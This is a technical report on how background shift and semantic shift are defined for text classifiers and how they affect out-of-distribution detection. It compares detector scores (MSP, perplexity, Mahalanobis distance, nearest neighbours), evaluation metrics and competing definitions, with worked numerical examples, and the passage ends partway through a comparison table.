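# Background shift and semantic shift in text: definitions, and what they do to the detection of unfamiliar inputs

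## Unfamiliar text and how its detection is measured

The text a classifier receives can differ from its training data through background shift or semantic shift. Background shift is a change in subject matter, genre or style that leaves the labels applicable. Semantic shift is a change in the meaning that decides the label, most often because the input belongs to a class absent from training. The distinction comes from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs, where it matters because a detector that works well on one kind of shift can fail on the other.

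A text classifier assigns each text a label from a fixed list. The list might contain only "positive" and "negative", for reviews, or 150 "intents", the things users can ask an assistant to do. Developers train the classifier on labelled texts, which researchers usually model as random draws from a probability distribution, the training distribution. New text from the same distribution is in-distribution (ID). Text from a different distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD), also called "out-of-domain" or "out-of-scope" in papers on dialogue systems. Taken literally, this definition makes nearly all new text OOD, since even last year's film reviews and this year's differ slightly in distribution. Developers of OOD detectors therefore have to decide which differences count, and researchers have made different choices.

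An ordinary classifier has no label for "none of these". A film-review classifier that receives a shopping list will still output "positive" or "negative", and nothing guarantees that it will do so with a low probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, warned that classifiers often fail silently in this way. One network, which they had trained on images of handwritten digits, gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. (The term "out-of-distribution detection" comes from their paper, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).)

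A system that can recognise an unfamiliar input can decline to answer or pass the case to a person. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, argued that assistants with a fixed list of intents cannot avoid unsupported requests, because most users do not know exactly what the list contains. An assistant that wrongly refuses a supported request only prompts the user to try again, whereas one that wrongly accepts an unsupported request gives a completely wrong response or carries out the wrong action. Zheng, Chen and Huang (2019), in *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems*, gave the example of a phone without a Bluetooth module whose owner says "Turn on the Bluetooth please". Many supported requests have the form "Turn on … please", so the classifier may still classify this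 one with high confidence.

### Two running examples

In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) applied the terms background shift and semantic shift in comparing detectors of unfamiliar text. Two of their illustrations are useful throughout this report.

In the first case, a background shift, a sentiment classifier trained on IMDB film reviews receives Goodreads book reviews. Words like "best" and "beautifully" indicate praise in both, but the surrounding vocabulary changes, with "book" replacing "movie". Every book review still has a correct label among those the classifier can assign, and the classifier may well assign it.

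The second is an assistant for booking flights, which a traveller asks for meal vouchers. The request could look very much like the training data, since it may be short and polite and come from the same sort of customer. It is still a semantic shift because no label on the list fits it, so any intent the classifier picks will be wrong.

Abstaining is clearly right in the voucher case, but the book reviews are harder to judge. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey that draws mostly on image recognition, calls detecting such inputs controversial, because developers normally want a classifier to carry over to new styles and domains. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) argues that accuracy tends to drop on such inputs, so it is sensible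 to reject them where mistakes have serious consequences. The disagreement is also relevant to the formal definitions, one of which splits the input into features while the other looks at the set of labels.

The terminology varies. Chen and colleagues call background shift "non-semantic shift", and the survey's nearest term is "covariate shift". Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes, uses "feature shift" as a synonym for covariate shift but includes the appearance of new classes among its examples, which the other authors would count as semantic shift. Linguists use "semantic shift" to mean a change in a word's meaning over time, as when "broadcast" went from meaning the sowing of seed to meaning transmission by radio, so a search for the phrase will turn up both literatures.

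### Scores and thresholds

Nearly all detectors have the same two parts. A scoring function turns the input $x$ into a single number, the detector score $S(x)$, and a threshold $\gamma$ turns the number into a decision:

$$\text{accept } x \text{ as ID if } S(x)\ge\gamma,\qquad \text{otherwise reject it as OOD.}$$

Here a high score means familiar text. Some papers use the opposite convention. For example, the detectors in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) reject an input when its score is high. Changing the sign of the score converts one convention to the other.

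Developers choose the threshold separately from the score. They seldom have a representative sample of the unfamiliar inputs that will arrive after release, so they often set the threshold from ID data alone, for instance at the level that accepts about 95% of held-out ID texts. Larson and colleagues did have some unsupported requests, and chose the threshold that gave the best validation result when they counted "out-of-scope" as one more intent.

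**Maximum softmax probability (MSP)** is the oldest and simplest of the scores in common use. Before it produces probabilities, a neural classifier computes a raw number $f_k(x)$, called a logit, for each of its $C$ labels. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities that add up to one, and MSP is the largest of them:

$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}e^{f_j(x)}},\qquad S_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_k\,p(y=k\mid x).$$

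The exponential turns modest differences between logits into large differences in probability. With two labels, logits of 2 and 0 give an MSP of 0.88, and logits of 4 and 0 give 0.98. MSP also cannot fall below $1/C$, which is 0.5 for the sentiment classifier and less than 0.01 for an assistant with 150 intents, so a threshold that suits one system is of little use for another.

**Perplexity** takes no account of the labels. It requires a language model, a program that assigns a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. For a text of $T$ tokens,

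$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big),\qquad S_{\text{PPL}}(x)=\frac{1}{\text{PPL}(x)}.$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20 and the score is 0.05. The score averages over tokens because the probability of a text shrinks with every added word, so long texts would otherwise look unfamiliar merely for being long. Experimenters usually first train the language model further on the ID texts, so that low perplexity indicates similarity to that collection and not just to ordinary English. Arora and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, so their score is already the reciprocal of perplexity.

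**Embedding distance** starts from the vector, or embedding, that a neural network computes for each text. Training texts form clouds of points in the space of these vectors, and a new text that lands far from the clouds looks unfamiliar. One way to measure "far" is the Mahalanobis distance. Write $z$ for the new text's embedding, $\mu_c$ for the average embedding of the training texts in class $c$, and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix, which records how widely the training embeddings spread around their own class averages in each direction. Then

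$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x)=-\min_{c}\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c).$$

The $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales each direction by its normal spread. Suppose the embeddings have a variance of 4 along one axis and 1 along another, and the two are uncorrelated. A text 2 units from the nearest class average along the first axis has a squared distance of $2^2/4=1$, and a text 2 units away along the second has $2^2/1=4$. Squaring does not change the ranking. Podolskiy and colleagues describe a version for unlabeled training texts that measures the distance to a single average of all of them. A good estimate of $\Sigma$ takes a fair amount of data, which a new assistant may not have. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) proposes a corrected estimate for when data is scarce and tests it with as few as five examples per intent.

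The Mahalanobis distance suits classes whose embeddings form roughly elliptical clouds. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that the embeddings from their image classifier failed a statistical test for that shape, and they measured the distance to individual training examples instead. They first scale every embedding to length one, then sort the training embeddings by distance from the new one, and use the distance to the $k$-th in the list:

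$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x)=-\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert .$$

Chen and colleagues, who applied the method to text, describe the score slightly differently, as the average distance to the nearest $k$ training texts, with $k=10$. To set the threshold, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes the $k$-th neighbour distance for every point in a reference set and chooses a value that a given share of those distances exceed. With 1,000 points and a share of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest distance.

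### AUROC, FPR95 and a trap in the name FAR95

A detector's quality depends partly on its threshold, and developers may reasonably want different thresholds. The most common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not require choosing one. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen OOD text. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and one whose scores are unrelated to whether a text is ID or OOD gets 50%. A figure well under 50% means that the detector systematically ranks OOD texts as more familiar than ID texts.

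An invented example makes the arithmetic concrete. A detector scores 20 film reviews (ID) and 20 book reviews (OOD), with these results:

| Detector score | Film reviews (ID) | Book reviews (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.85 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 10 |

There are 20 × 20 = 400 ways to pair a film review with a book review. Each of the 16 film reviews at 0.95 outranks 19 book reviews, which makes 304 correct pairs. The other four film reviews each outrank the 10 book reviews at the bottom, for another 40. AUROC is 344/400, or 86%.

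FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, fixes the threshold instead. It is the share of OOD texts accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID texts, so lower is better. In the example, a threshold of 0.85 accepts 19 of the 20 film reviews and 10 of the 20 book reviews, so FPR95 is 50%. A useless detector would score about 95%, because it would accept both kinds of text at the same rate.

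Neither number depends on how common unfamiliar texts are, so both can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose the same detector, with the threshold at 0.85, handles 1,000 film reviews and only 10 book reviews. It rejects about 50 film reviews and 5 book reviews, so about 50 of its 55 rejections are mistakes. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on the proportion of unfamiliar texts.

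Two of the main papers on text use a third name, FAR95, for different quantities. Chen and colleagues use it to mean FPR95, the share of OOD texts accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID texts. Arora and colleagues use it to mean the share of ID texts rejected when the detector rejects 95% of OOD texts. In the example, the threshold has to rise above 0.90 to reject 19 of the 20 book reviews, and 4 of the 20 film reviews then fall below it. The same scores therefore give a FAR95 of 50% in the first sense and 20% in the second. AUROC avoids this ambiguity because its value is the same whichever class counts as "positive".

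The choice of which rate to fix can change which detector performs better. Podolskiy and colleagues reported both versions on CLINC150, Larson and colleagues' dataset of 150 intents. With the threshold set to catch 95% of unsupported requests, MSP from an LSTM (an older type of neural network) wrongly rejected 31.2% of supported requests, while a detector based on the ratio of two language models' probabilities wrongly rejected 37.0%. With the threshold set to accept 95% of supported requests, the ratio-based detector did better, accepting 39.9% of unsupported requests compared with 50.7% for MSP.

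## Defining the two shifts by splitting the input into features

One way to define the two shifts formally is to divide every input into background features and semantic features, then name each shift after the features that change. The division comes from *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, in which Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) tried to recognise DNA sequences from bacteria that were missing from the training data. They trained an LSTM on sequences from ten known classes of bacteria to assign a probability to a string of DNA letters, as a language model does for text.

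These probabilities barely separated known bacteria from unknown ones, with an AUROC of 62.6%. They depended heavily on GC-content, the share of letters in a sequence that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. A sequence from an unknown bacterium could therefore get a high probability because of its GC-content, even if it contained no pattern characteristic of the known classes. A model trained on clothing photographs did worse, with an AUROC of about 9%, because it usually gave handwritten digits higher probabilities than clothes. An image's probability rose with its proportion of black pixels (correlation 0.85).

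### Cancelling the background

Ren and colleagues explained both failures by assuming that every input combines two components. The background component follows general statistics of the population, such as GC-content or the number of black pixels. The semantic component consists of "patterns specific to the in-distribution data". For text, they suggested treating very common words, like "the" and "of", as background and the remaining words as semantic.

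Formally, an input has $D$ positions, $x=(x_1,\dots,x_D)$, and each position has a hidden marker that is either $B$ (the background source produced it) or $S$ (the semantic source did). Write $x_B$ for all the background positions together and $x_S$ for all the semantic ones. Ren and colleagues assumed, "for simplicity", that the two sources are independent, meaning that knowing one part of the input tells you nothing about the other. The probability of the input is then a product:

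$$p(x)=p(x_B)\,p(x_S).$$

If most positions are background, the first factor can swamp the second. A detector would do better to use $p(x_S)$ alone, but nobody observes the markers. Ren and colleagues got round this by training a second model, the background model $p_0$, on corrupted copies of the training inputs. In most of their experiments it worked well to replace a random 10% to 20% of the positions, which damages the characteristic patterns but leaves the general statistics largely intact. The detector score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Applying the product above to both models gives

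$$\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}=\log\frac{p(x_B)}{p_0(x_B)}+\log\frac{p(x_S)}{p_0(x_S)}\;\approx\;\log\frac{p(x_S)}{p_0(x_S)}.$$

The background term drops out when both models give the background about the same probability, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

Some invented numbers show how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose the flight assistant receives a request to change a booking, which it supports, and a request for meal vouchers, which it does not. Both models give the common words a probability of $10^{-6}$ in the booking request and $10^{-4}$ in the voucher request, which has plainer phrasing. The remaining words of the booking request get $10^{-5}$ from the main model and $10^{-8}$ from the background model, while those of the voucher request get $10^{-6}$ from both. The main model alone then gives $10^{-11}$ for the booking request and $10^{-10}$ for the voucher request, so the unsupported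 request looks ten times more familiar. Dividing the main model's probability by the background model's gives 1,000 for the booking request and 1 for the voucher request, which correctly ranks the supported request as more familiar.

The ratio raised the AUROC for telling clothes from digits from about 9% to over 99%. The improvement on bacteria, the problem that motivated the method, was much smaller, from 62.6% to 75.5%. Ren and colleagues chose the background model's settings for bacteria using other unfamiliar classes, which a developer may not have, but they found that simulated unfamiliar inputs could serve the same purpose.

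The cancellation requires more than independence. Both models have to describe the background equally well, and the main model has to be more sharply concentrated than the background model on the semantic part, or the term that survives will carry little information. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) names the first of these requirements as a drawback of the method. It is a demanding one for text. A language model computes the probability of each word from all the words before it, so for a text the ratio becomes

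$$\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}\;\approx\sum_{d\,:\,x_d\in x_S}\log\frac{p(x_d\mid x_1,\dots,x_{d-1})}{p_0(x_d\mid x_1,\dots,x_{d-1})}.$$

The words before position $d$ include both background and semantic words. The background terms therefore vanish only if the two models assign the same probability to "the" after a particular film title or verb, not just the same probability overall. Training on corrupted text tends to make a model's predictions less certain for every next word, including common ones, so some of the background is likely to remain.

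### The comparison model decides what is "semantic"

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, doubted that anyone could learn the split in practice, and argued that the ratio does not need it. They considered low probability a poor sign that an input comes from a different source. For example, if the training data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the unfamiliar data from one with mean 0 and variance 0.01, the unfamiliar points cluster where the training density is highest. Even under a perfect model of the training data, their average log density is 0.495 higher than that of the training data.

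Deciding which of two distributions produced an input is a different problem. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical theorem of statistics, shows that the best possible score for it is the ratio of the input's probabilities under the two distributions. Developers can't compute this ratio because they don't know the distribution of the unfamiliar inputs. On this account, Ren and colleagues' background model stands in for that unknown distribution, and "semantic" means whatever is present in the training data and absent from the stand-in.

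For text, the method's results depend heavily on what the background model is trained on. In *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) trained it on the system's own sentences with random words swapped for others. One variant drew the replacements in proportion to each word's frequency in the training data. If the training data were film reviews, "movie" would remain common in the corrupted copies, so its frequency would be part of the background and largely cancel out of the likelihood ratio.

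Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compared a large language model before and after further training on the ID texts. The original model represents the background. It was trained on text of all kinds, in which "movie" is much rarer than in film reviews, so the same word would now count as semantic.

The second version generally gave better results. On CLINC150, where the unfamiliar inputs are unsupported requests, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 91.7% for the ratio with the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2, 88.3% for Gangal and colleagues' method and 82.1% for plain probability. The ratio did worse than plain probability at detecting spam in a collection of text messages, with 86.6% against 96.0%. Spammers misspell words to get past filters, and misspellings are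 improbable under the general model too, so dividing by its probability removes some of the evidence of spam. In his 2026 lecture notes, Valdenegro-Toro still lists the choice of background as an open difficulty, because the user has to discover the background statistics of the data before training a model of them.

### Four equations for text classification

In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He took over the division into two independent parts but tied it to the classifier's labels. They start from a representation $\phi(x)$, a list of numbers that describes the text $x$, and impose four conditions, in which $y$ stands for the label:

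$$\phi(x)=[\phi_s(x);\,\phi_b(x)]\tag{1}$$

Here $\phi_s(x)$ holds the semantic features and $\phi_b(x)$ the background features, and no feature belongs to both. The other three conditions concern probabilities:

$$p(x)=p(\phi_s(x))\,p(\phi_b(x))\tag{2}$$

$$p(\phi_b(x)\mid y)=p(\phi_b(x))\quad\text{for every label }y\tag{3}$$

$$p(\phi_s(x)\mid y)\neq p(\phi_s(x))\quad\text{for every label }y\tag{4}$$

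The two parts are independent (equation 2), so knowing a review's topic, for example, does not help predict which words of praise or blame it contains. The background is also independent of the label (equation 3). If half of all reviews are about films, then half of the positive reviews and half of the negative reviews are about films. The semantic features must depend on the label (equation 4), as "beautifully" does if it is more common in praise than in complaint. The probabilities in these equations are the true ones, not a model's estimates. A background shift is then a change in the distribution of $\phi_b$ between training and use, and a semantic shift is a change in the distribution of $\phi_s$.

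The two definitions classify some words differently. In a collection of film reviews, "movie", "actor" and "screenplay" are semantic in Ren and colleagues' sense because they are specific to the in-distribution data. They are background in Arora and colleagues' sense if they are equally common in positive and negative reviews. A word like "best" may be semantic for Arora and colleagues, because it depends on the label, but background for Ren and colleagues, because it is common in most kinds of English and a ratio against a general language model could cancel much of its effect. When the film-review classifier receives book reviews, the change that Arora and colleagues class as a background shift is therefore largely a change in what Ren and colleagues would call the semantic component. Ren and colleagues counted an input as OOD only if it belonged to a new class, but their ratio does not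 involve classes.

In principle, the two meanings can diverge completely. In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) considered an input made of two independent parts and a network whose training task involves only one of them. They proved that if the network keeps only what its task requires, it retains no information about the other part. If the labels depend on that other part, no detector built on the network can tell known classes from new ones. In their illustration, an image network trained without labels gave little weight to eyebrows and mouths, and so could not pick out unfamiliar facial expressions. The result applies less to a language model, because its task is to predict every word, including the ones that decide the label. Still, a score that weights all words equally may respond mostly to words unrelated to the label.

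Labels do not always help, however. Zhang and colleagues compared the label-free ratio with Podolskiy and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector, which uses intent labels. On CLINC150, which has 150 intents, the Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 98.2%, compared with 91.7% for the ratio. On SNIPS, a similar dataset from which they kept only five intents as ID, the ratio reached 99.3% and the Mahalanobis detector 97.8%. They suggested that the number of classes explains the difference, because 150 labels carry much more information than five.

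### Applying the definition

Real datasets rarely differ in only one part, so Arora and colleagues classed each shift by its most prominent part. One example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The dataset MNLI has three labels ("entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction"), while RTE has two ("entailment" and "non-entailment"). They still classed the move from MNLI to RTE as a background shift, because the texts come from different domains and the task needs similar features in both. This judgement is sensible, but two researchers who agreed on all four equations could still disagree about which part of a shift is more prominent.

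Under the equations, a semantic shift can also occur without a new class. Arora and colleagues classify a set of edited IMDB reviews as this kind of semantic shift. Annotators had reversed each review's sentiment with as few changes as possible, so the edited reviews were still about films and still positive or negative.

Even a change in the proportion of positive reviews would count as a semantic shift under the definition. Suppose "beautifully" appears in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones. If the two labels are equally common, the word appears in 17.5% of all reviews. If a run of good films raises the share of positive reviews to 90%, it appears in 27.5%. The distribution of a semantic feature has then changed, although each review is as easy to classify as before.

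Equation 3, the independence of background and label, is easy to violate. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained image classifiers to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and varied the strength of the violation by changing how often each kind of bird appeared against its usual scenery. At 50%, the scenery carried no information about the label, as equation 3 requires. At 90%, nine in ten waterbirds appeared against water and nine in ten landbirds against land.

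They then tested a detector on landscapes with no birds in them. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, it accepted 59.9% of the empty landscapes at the 50% setting and 74.4% at the 90% setting. Results varied by about 12 percentage points between training runs, so the size of that increase is uncertain. The increase was larger for a set of unrelated scenes, from 19.7% to 57.4%. At an intermediate setting of 70%, the classifiers labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes "waterbird", so they had evidently learned to use the scenery.

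### A word whose meaning depends on the topic

Background features can cause trouble even when all four equations hold, because a feature may carry no information about the label by itself and yet determine how to interpret another feature.

The sentiment a word expresses can depend on the domain. *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?*, Turney's early paper on classifying reviews, pointed out that "unpredictable" is probably a complaint in "unpredictable steering" but could be praise in "unpredictable plot". *Learning Domain-Sensitive and Sentiment-Aware Word Embeddings* (2018) gives the example of "lightweight", which is positive for electronics and negative for films. In *Detecting Domain Polarity-Changes of Words in a Sentiment Lexicon*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2020) reported that many words in sentiment lexicons, which are lists of positive and negative words, are positive in some domains and negative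 in others.

Suppose, for example, that a population of reviews is split equally between films and cars, and that half the reviews of each are positive. The only semantic feature is whether the review contains "unpredictable", and the only background feature is the topic. The invented figures below give the share of reviews that contain the word.

| Topic | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | All reviews |
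|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Cars | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Both together | 60% | 40% | 50% |

All four equations hold. The two features are separate, as equation 1 requires. The word appears in 50% of film reviews and 50% of car reviews, so it is independent of the topic (equation 2). Films make up half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so the topic is independent of the label (equation 3). The word appears in 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones, so it depends on the label (equation 4).

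Among reviews that contain the word, the probability of a positive label still depends heavily on the topic. It is 0.9 for film reviews and 0.3 for car reviews.

A classifier trained on the film reviews alone, using only this word, will learn to output "positive" when the word is present and "negative" when it is absent, which is right for 90% of film reviews. On car reviews, the same rule is right for only the 30% of positive reviews that contain the word and the 30% of negative reviews that lack it, so its accuracy falls to 30%, worse than a coin toss. Yet the word is exactly as common in car reviews as in film reviews, and only the topic has changed, so this is a pure background shift under the definition.

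What the four equations leave out is independence given the label. It requires that, among reviews with the same label, the topic and the word tell you nothing about each other:

$$p(\phi_s(x),\phi_b(x)\mid y)=p(\phi_s(x)\mid y)\,p(\phi_b(x)\mid y).$$

The example violates this extra condition. Of the positive reviews, 60% contain the word and 50% are about films, so if the two were independent, 30% would be film reviews that contain the word. The actual share is 45%, because 90% of the positive film reviews contain the word. Arora and colleagues rely on this condition, without listing it, when they explain why a classifier's confidence depends mainly on semantic features.

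The missing condition could replace equation 2. Together with equation 3 it gives $p(\phi_s,\phi_b\mid y)=p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(\phi_b)$, and averaging both sides over the labels gives $p(\phi_s,\phi_b)=p(\phi_s)\,p(\phi_b)$, which is the independence in equation 2. The converse is false, as the table shows.

If the word instead appeared in 10% of positive car reviews and 90% of negative ones, the reverse of the pattern for films, it would appear in 50% of positive reviews overall and 50% of negative ones. Equation 4 would then fail, and neither the word nor the topic would qualify as a semantic feature, even though the two together identify the label 90% of the time.

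Turney's program scored two-word phrases because a phrase like "unpredictable steering" is much less ambiguous than "unpredictable" alone. But the phrase also shows that the review is about a car. A semantic feature of this kind is not independent of the topic, so it violates equation 2.

The developer of the film classifier can't find the problem by checking the training data either, because every review there is about a film, and a feature that never varies is independent of everything else. Training also doesn't push the classifier to represent the topic, since the topic can't help it predict the labels. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in image classifiers. Their inputs also have two independent parts, but the label may depend on both. They proved that a classifier trained on a single domain retains nothing about that domain if it keeps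 only the information it needs for its labels. Their example is a network that would label Barney, a purple cartoon character, a dinosaur, because colour never mattered in training. Real networks discard less information than the theorem assumes, but the effect still appeared in practice. With a classifier for medical images, a detector set to accept 95% of those images also accepted 53% of handwritten digits.

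Adding independence given the label would fix the definition, but the topic in the example would then count as a semantic feature instead of background. The move from films to cars would therefore be a semantic shift, even though one of the classifier's labels is still correct for every car review.

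## Defining the two shifts by the set of labels

A more common definition, especially in image recognition, uses the set of labels instead of features. The shift is semantic if the new inputs belong to classes outside that set. If the classes are the same and only the inputs differ, it is a covariate shift, the counterpart of background shift. Under this definition, moving a sentiment classifier from film reviews to car reviews is not a semantic shift, no matter how many words change meaning, because the labels stay the same.

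### From open-set recognition to text

The definition matches open-set recognition, in which a classifier has to label inputs from the classes it knows and reject inputs from any other class. In an example from Yang and colleagues' survey, experimenters train on six of the ten handwritten digits and treat the other four as unknown. All ten come from the same collection, so the unknown digits differ from the known ones in little besides class. Researchers on OOD detection more often used a second dataset that shares no classes with the first, so style and class change together.

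Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, separated the two changes. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x,y)$ be the training distribution of images $x$ and labels $y$. Under a non-semantic shift, the new data follow a different distribution $p_{\text{out}}(x,y)$ over the same labels, as when photographs of dogs give way to sketches of dogs. Under a semantic shift, they follow $p_{\text{out}}(x,\bar y)$, where

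$$\{\bar y\}\cap\{y\}=\varnothing ,$$

meaning that no new label is also a training label. In their experiments, the training data were photographs of one group of object classes. Photographs of a second group gave a semantic shift, sketches of the first group a non-semantic shift, and sketches of the second group both. They nevertheless proposed a single score for both kinds of shift, because a model generally cannot tell which of the two it is facing.

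Yang and colleagues express the same idea through the distribution of labels, $P(Y)$, and call a shift semantic when $P(Y)$ changes. That condition is too weak by itself, since a run of good films also changes $P(Y)$. They therefore add that OOD data should share no labels with the training data, and their definition depends mostly on this second requirement.

*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) applies the definition to text. It credits Arora and colleagues with the distinction between the two shifts but defines it by labels rather than features. The training data have classes $1,\dots,K$, and at test time an extra class, $K+1$, covers inputs that belong to none of them. A good system makes as few mistakes as possible over all $K+1$ classes. The flight assistant's only correct output for a meal-voucher request is $K+1$. A film-review classifier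 makes a mistake if it rejects a book review, because the only correct output is the review's sentiment.

Covariate shift has a definition of its own, which comes from statistics. The joint distribution of inputs and labels is a product of two factors, $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$. Under covariate shift, only the first factor changes between training and testing:

$$p_{\text{tr}}(x)\neq p_{\text{te}}(x),\qquad p_{\text{tr}}(y\mid x)=p_{\text{te}}(y\mid x).$$

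Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, still define covariate shift by this equation and semantic shift by disjoint sets of labels, and they treat both definitions as established. They then argue that disjointness presupposes a complete list of categories, which general-purpose models do not have. Neither definition covers the case where the list of labels stays the same but the second factor, $p(y\mid x)$, changes, so that the same text should now get a different label.

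### When the relation between text and label changes

Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, built a taxonomy around the two factors and used it to classify experiments from 449 papers. They call a change in only $p(x)$ covariate shift, a change in only $p(y\mid x)$ "label shift" (other researchers call this concept shift), and a change in both "full shift". Two further categories cover experiments with several shifts and experiments where researchers assumed a shift without checking for one.

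Hupkes and colleagues illustrate label shift with the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. They note that this becomes covariate shift if the input also states what the product is. The same applies to the word "unpredictable" in the invented reviews of films and cars. Given the word alone, the probability that the review is positive drops from 0.9 to 0.3 when the topic changes. If the input includes the topic, both probabilities stay the same and only the mix of inputs changes. Whether the relation between input and label has changed therefore depends on how much context counts as input. Their convention is to class a change of domain as covariate shift if the task stays the same, though they concede in a footnote that it may alter the labels too.

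Other authors use "semantic shift" for a change in the relation between inputs and labels. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, define it as any change in $P(Y\mid X)$, whether or not the inputs change as well. Yet they attribute it to new classes, and their example is a classifier for dogs and cats that encounters a fox. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, use a stricter definition that also requires $P(X)$ to stay the same. But they test detectors on object classes that are missing from the training data, and new kinds of object bring new images, which change $P(X)$.

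Taken literally, their definition would make semantic shift impossible to detect. A detector's score depends only on the input, so if the inputs have the same distribution before and after the shift, the scores do too, and every detector has an AUROC of 50%. For example, if an airline moves seat-change requests from the label "change booking" to "seating", the wording of the requests stays the same, so a detector can't use it to identify the change.

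A new class also need not change the relation. Suppose an annotator labels requests for the flight assistant and may answer "none of these". She would have given that answer to the voucher request both before and after the assistant's release. Her rule stays the same and only the requests change, so this is a covariate shift according to the equation. If we treat $p_{\text{tr}}(y\mid x)$ as undefined for a request that the training distribution never produces, the equation does not apply, but the shift is still not a change in the relation.

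The relation does change for a text that could belong to either a known class or a new one. Suppose that 9 out of every 9,000 training requests read "I need a voucher", and all of them ask for a flight voucher, which the assistant can issue. After release, the assistant receives 1,000 unsupported requests for every 9,000 supported ones, and 10 of the unsupported ones use the same words to ask for a meal voucher. The probability that the assistant can help someone who writes this falls from 100% to 9/19, or about 47%. So the relation changes most clearly for ambiguous requests, which a detector has little chance of identifying as unsupported, rather than for the plainly unfamiliar requests that most researchers mean by new classes.

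"Label shift" is also used inconsistently. In *Text Meets Topology*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) present a benchmark of texts connected in a network, such as papers that cite one another. They withhold roughly 10% to 40% of the classes from training and call the result label shift, though most of the authors above would call it semantic shift. In statistics, "label shift" usually means a change in the proportions of the labels. The main uses are as follows.

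| Term | Meaning | Used this way by |
|---|---|---|
| Background shift | Features unrelated to the label change | Arora and colleagues |
| Non-semantic shift | Same classes, different form, domain or style | Hsu and colleagues; Lang and colleagues |
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$ changes and $p(y\mid x)$ does not | Hupkes and colleagues; Tamang and colleagues; Wang, Vaze and Han; Lin and colleagues |
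| Covariate shift (looser sense) | Inputs change and the list of labels does not | Yang and colleagues |
| Semantic shift | Features related to the label change | Arora and colleagues |
| Semantic shift | Inputs belong to classes absent from training | Hsu and colleagues; Yang and colleagues; Lang and colleagues; Lin and colleagues |
| Semantic shift | $p(y\mid x)$ changes | Tamang and colleagues; Wang, Vaze and Han, if $p(x)$ stays the same |
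| Label shift, concept shift | $p(y\mid x)$ changes and $p(x)$ does not | Hupkes and colleagues |
| Label shift | Inputs belong to withheld classes | *Text Meets Topology* |
| Label shift | The proportions of the labels change | Statisticians |
| Full shift | Both $p(x)$ and $p(y\mid x)$ change | Hupkes and colleagues |

### Five cases under three definitions

The table below compares the definitions on five cases that Arora and colleagues discuss. The "feature split" column gives their classification. The last column applies Tamang and colleagues' equations literally, ignoring their examples.

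| Case | Feature split | New label | Changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews for a film-review classifier | Background | Covariate | Covariate |
| Meal-voucher request | Semantic | Semantic | Covariate or undefined |
| Question that its passage cannot answer | Semantic | Semantic, unless "no answer" is a label | Covariate or undefined |
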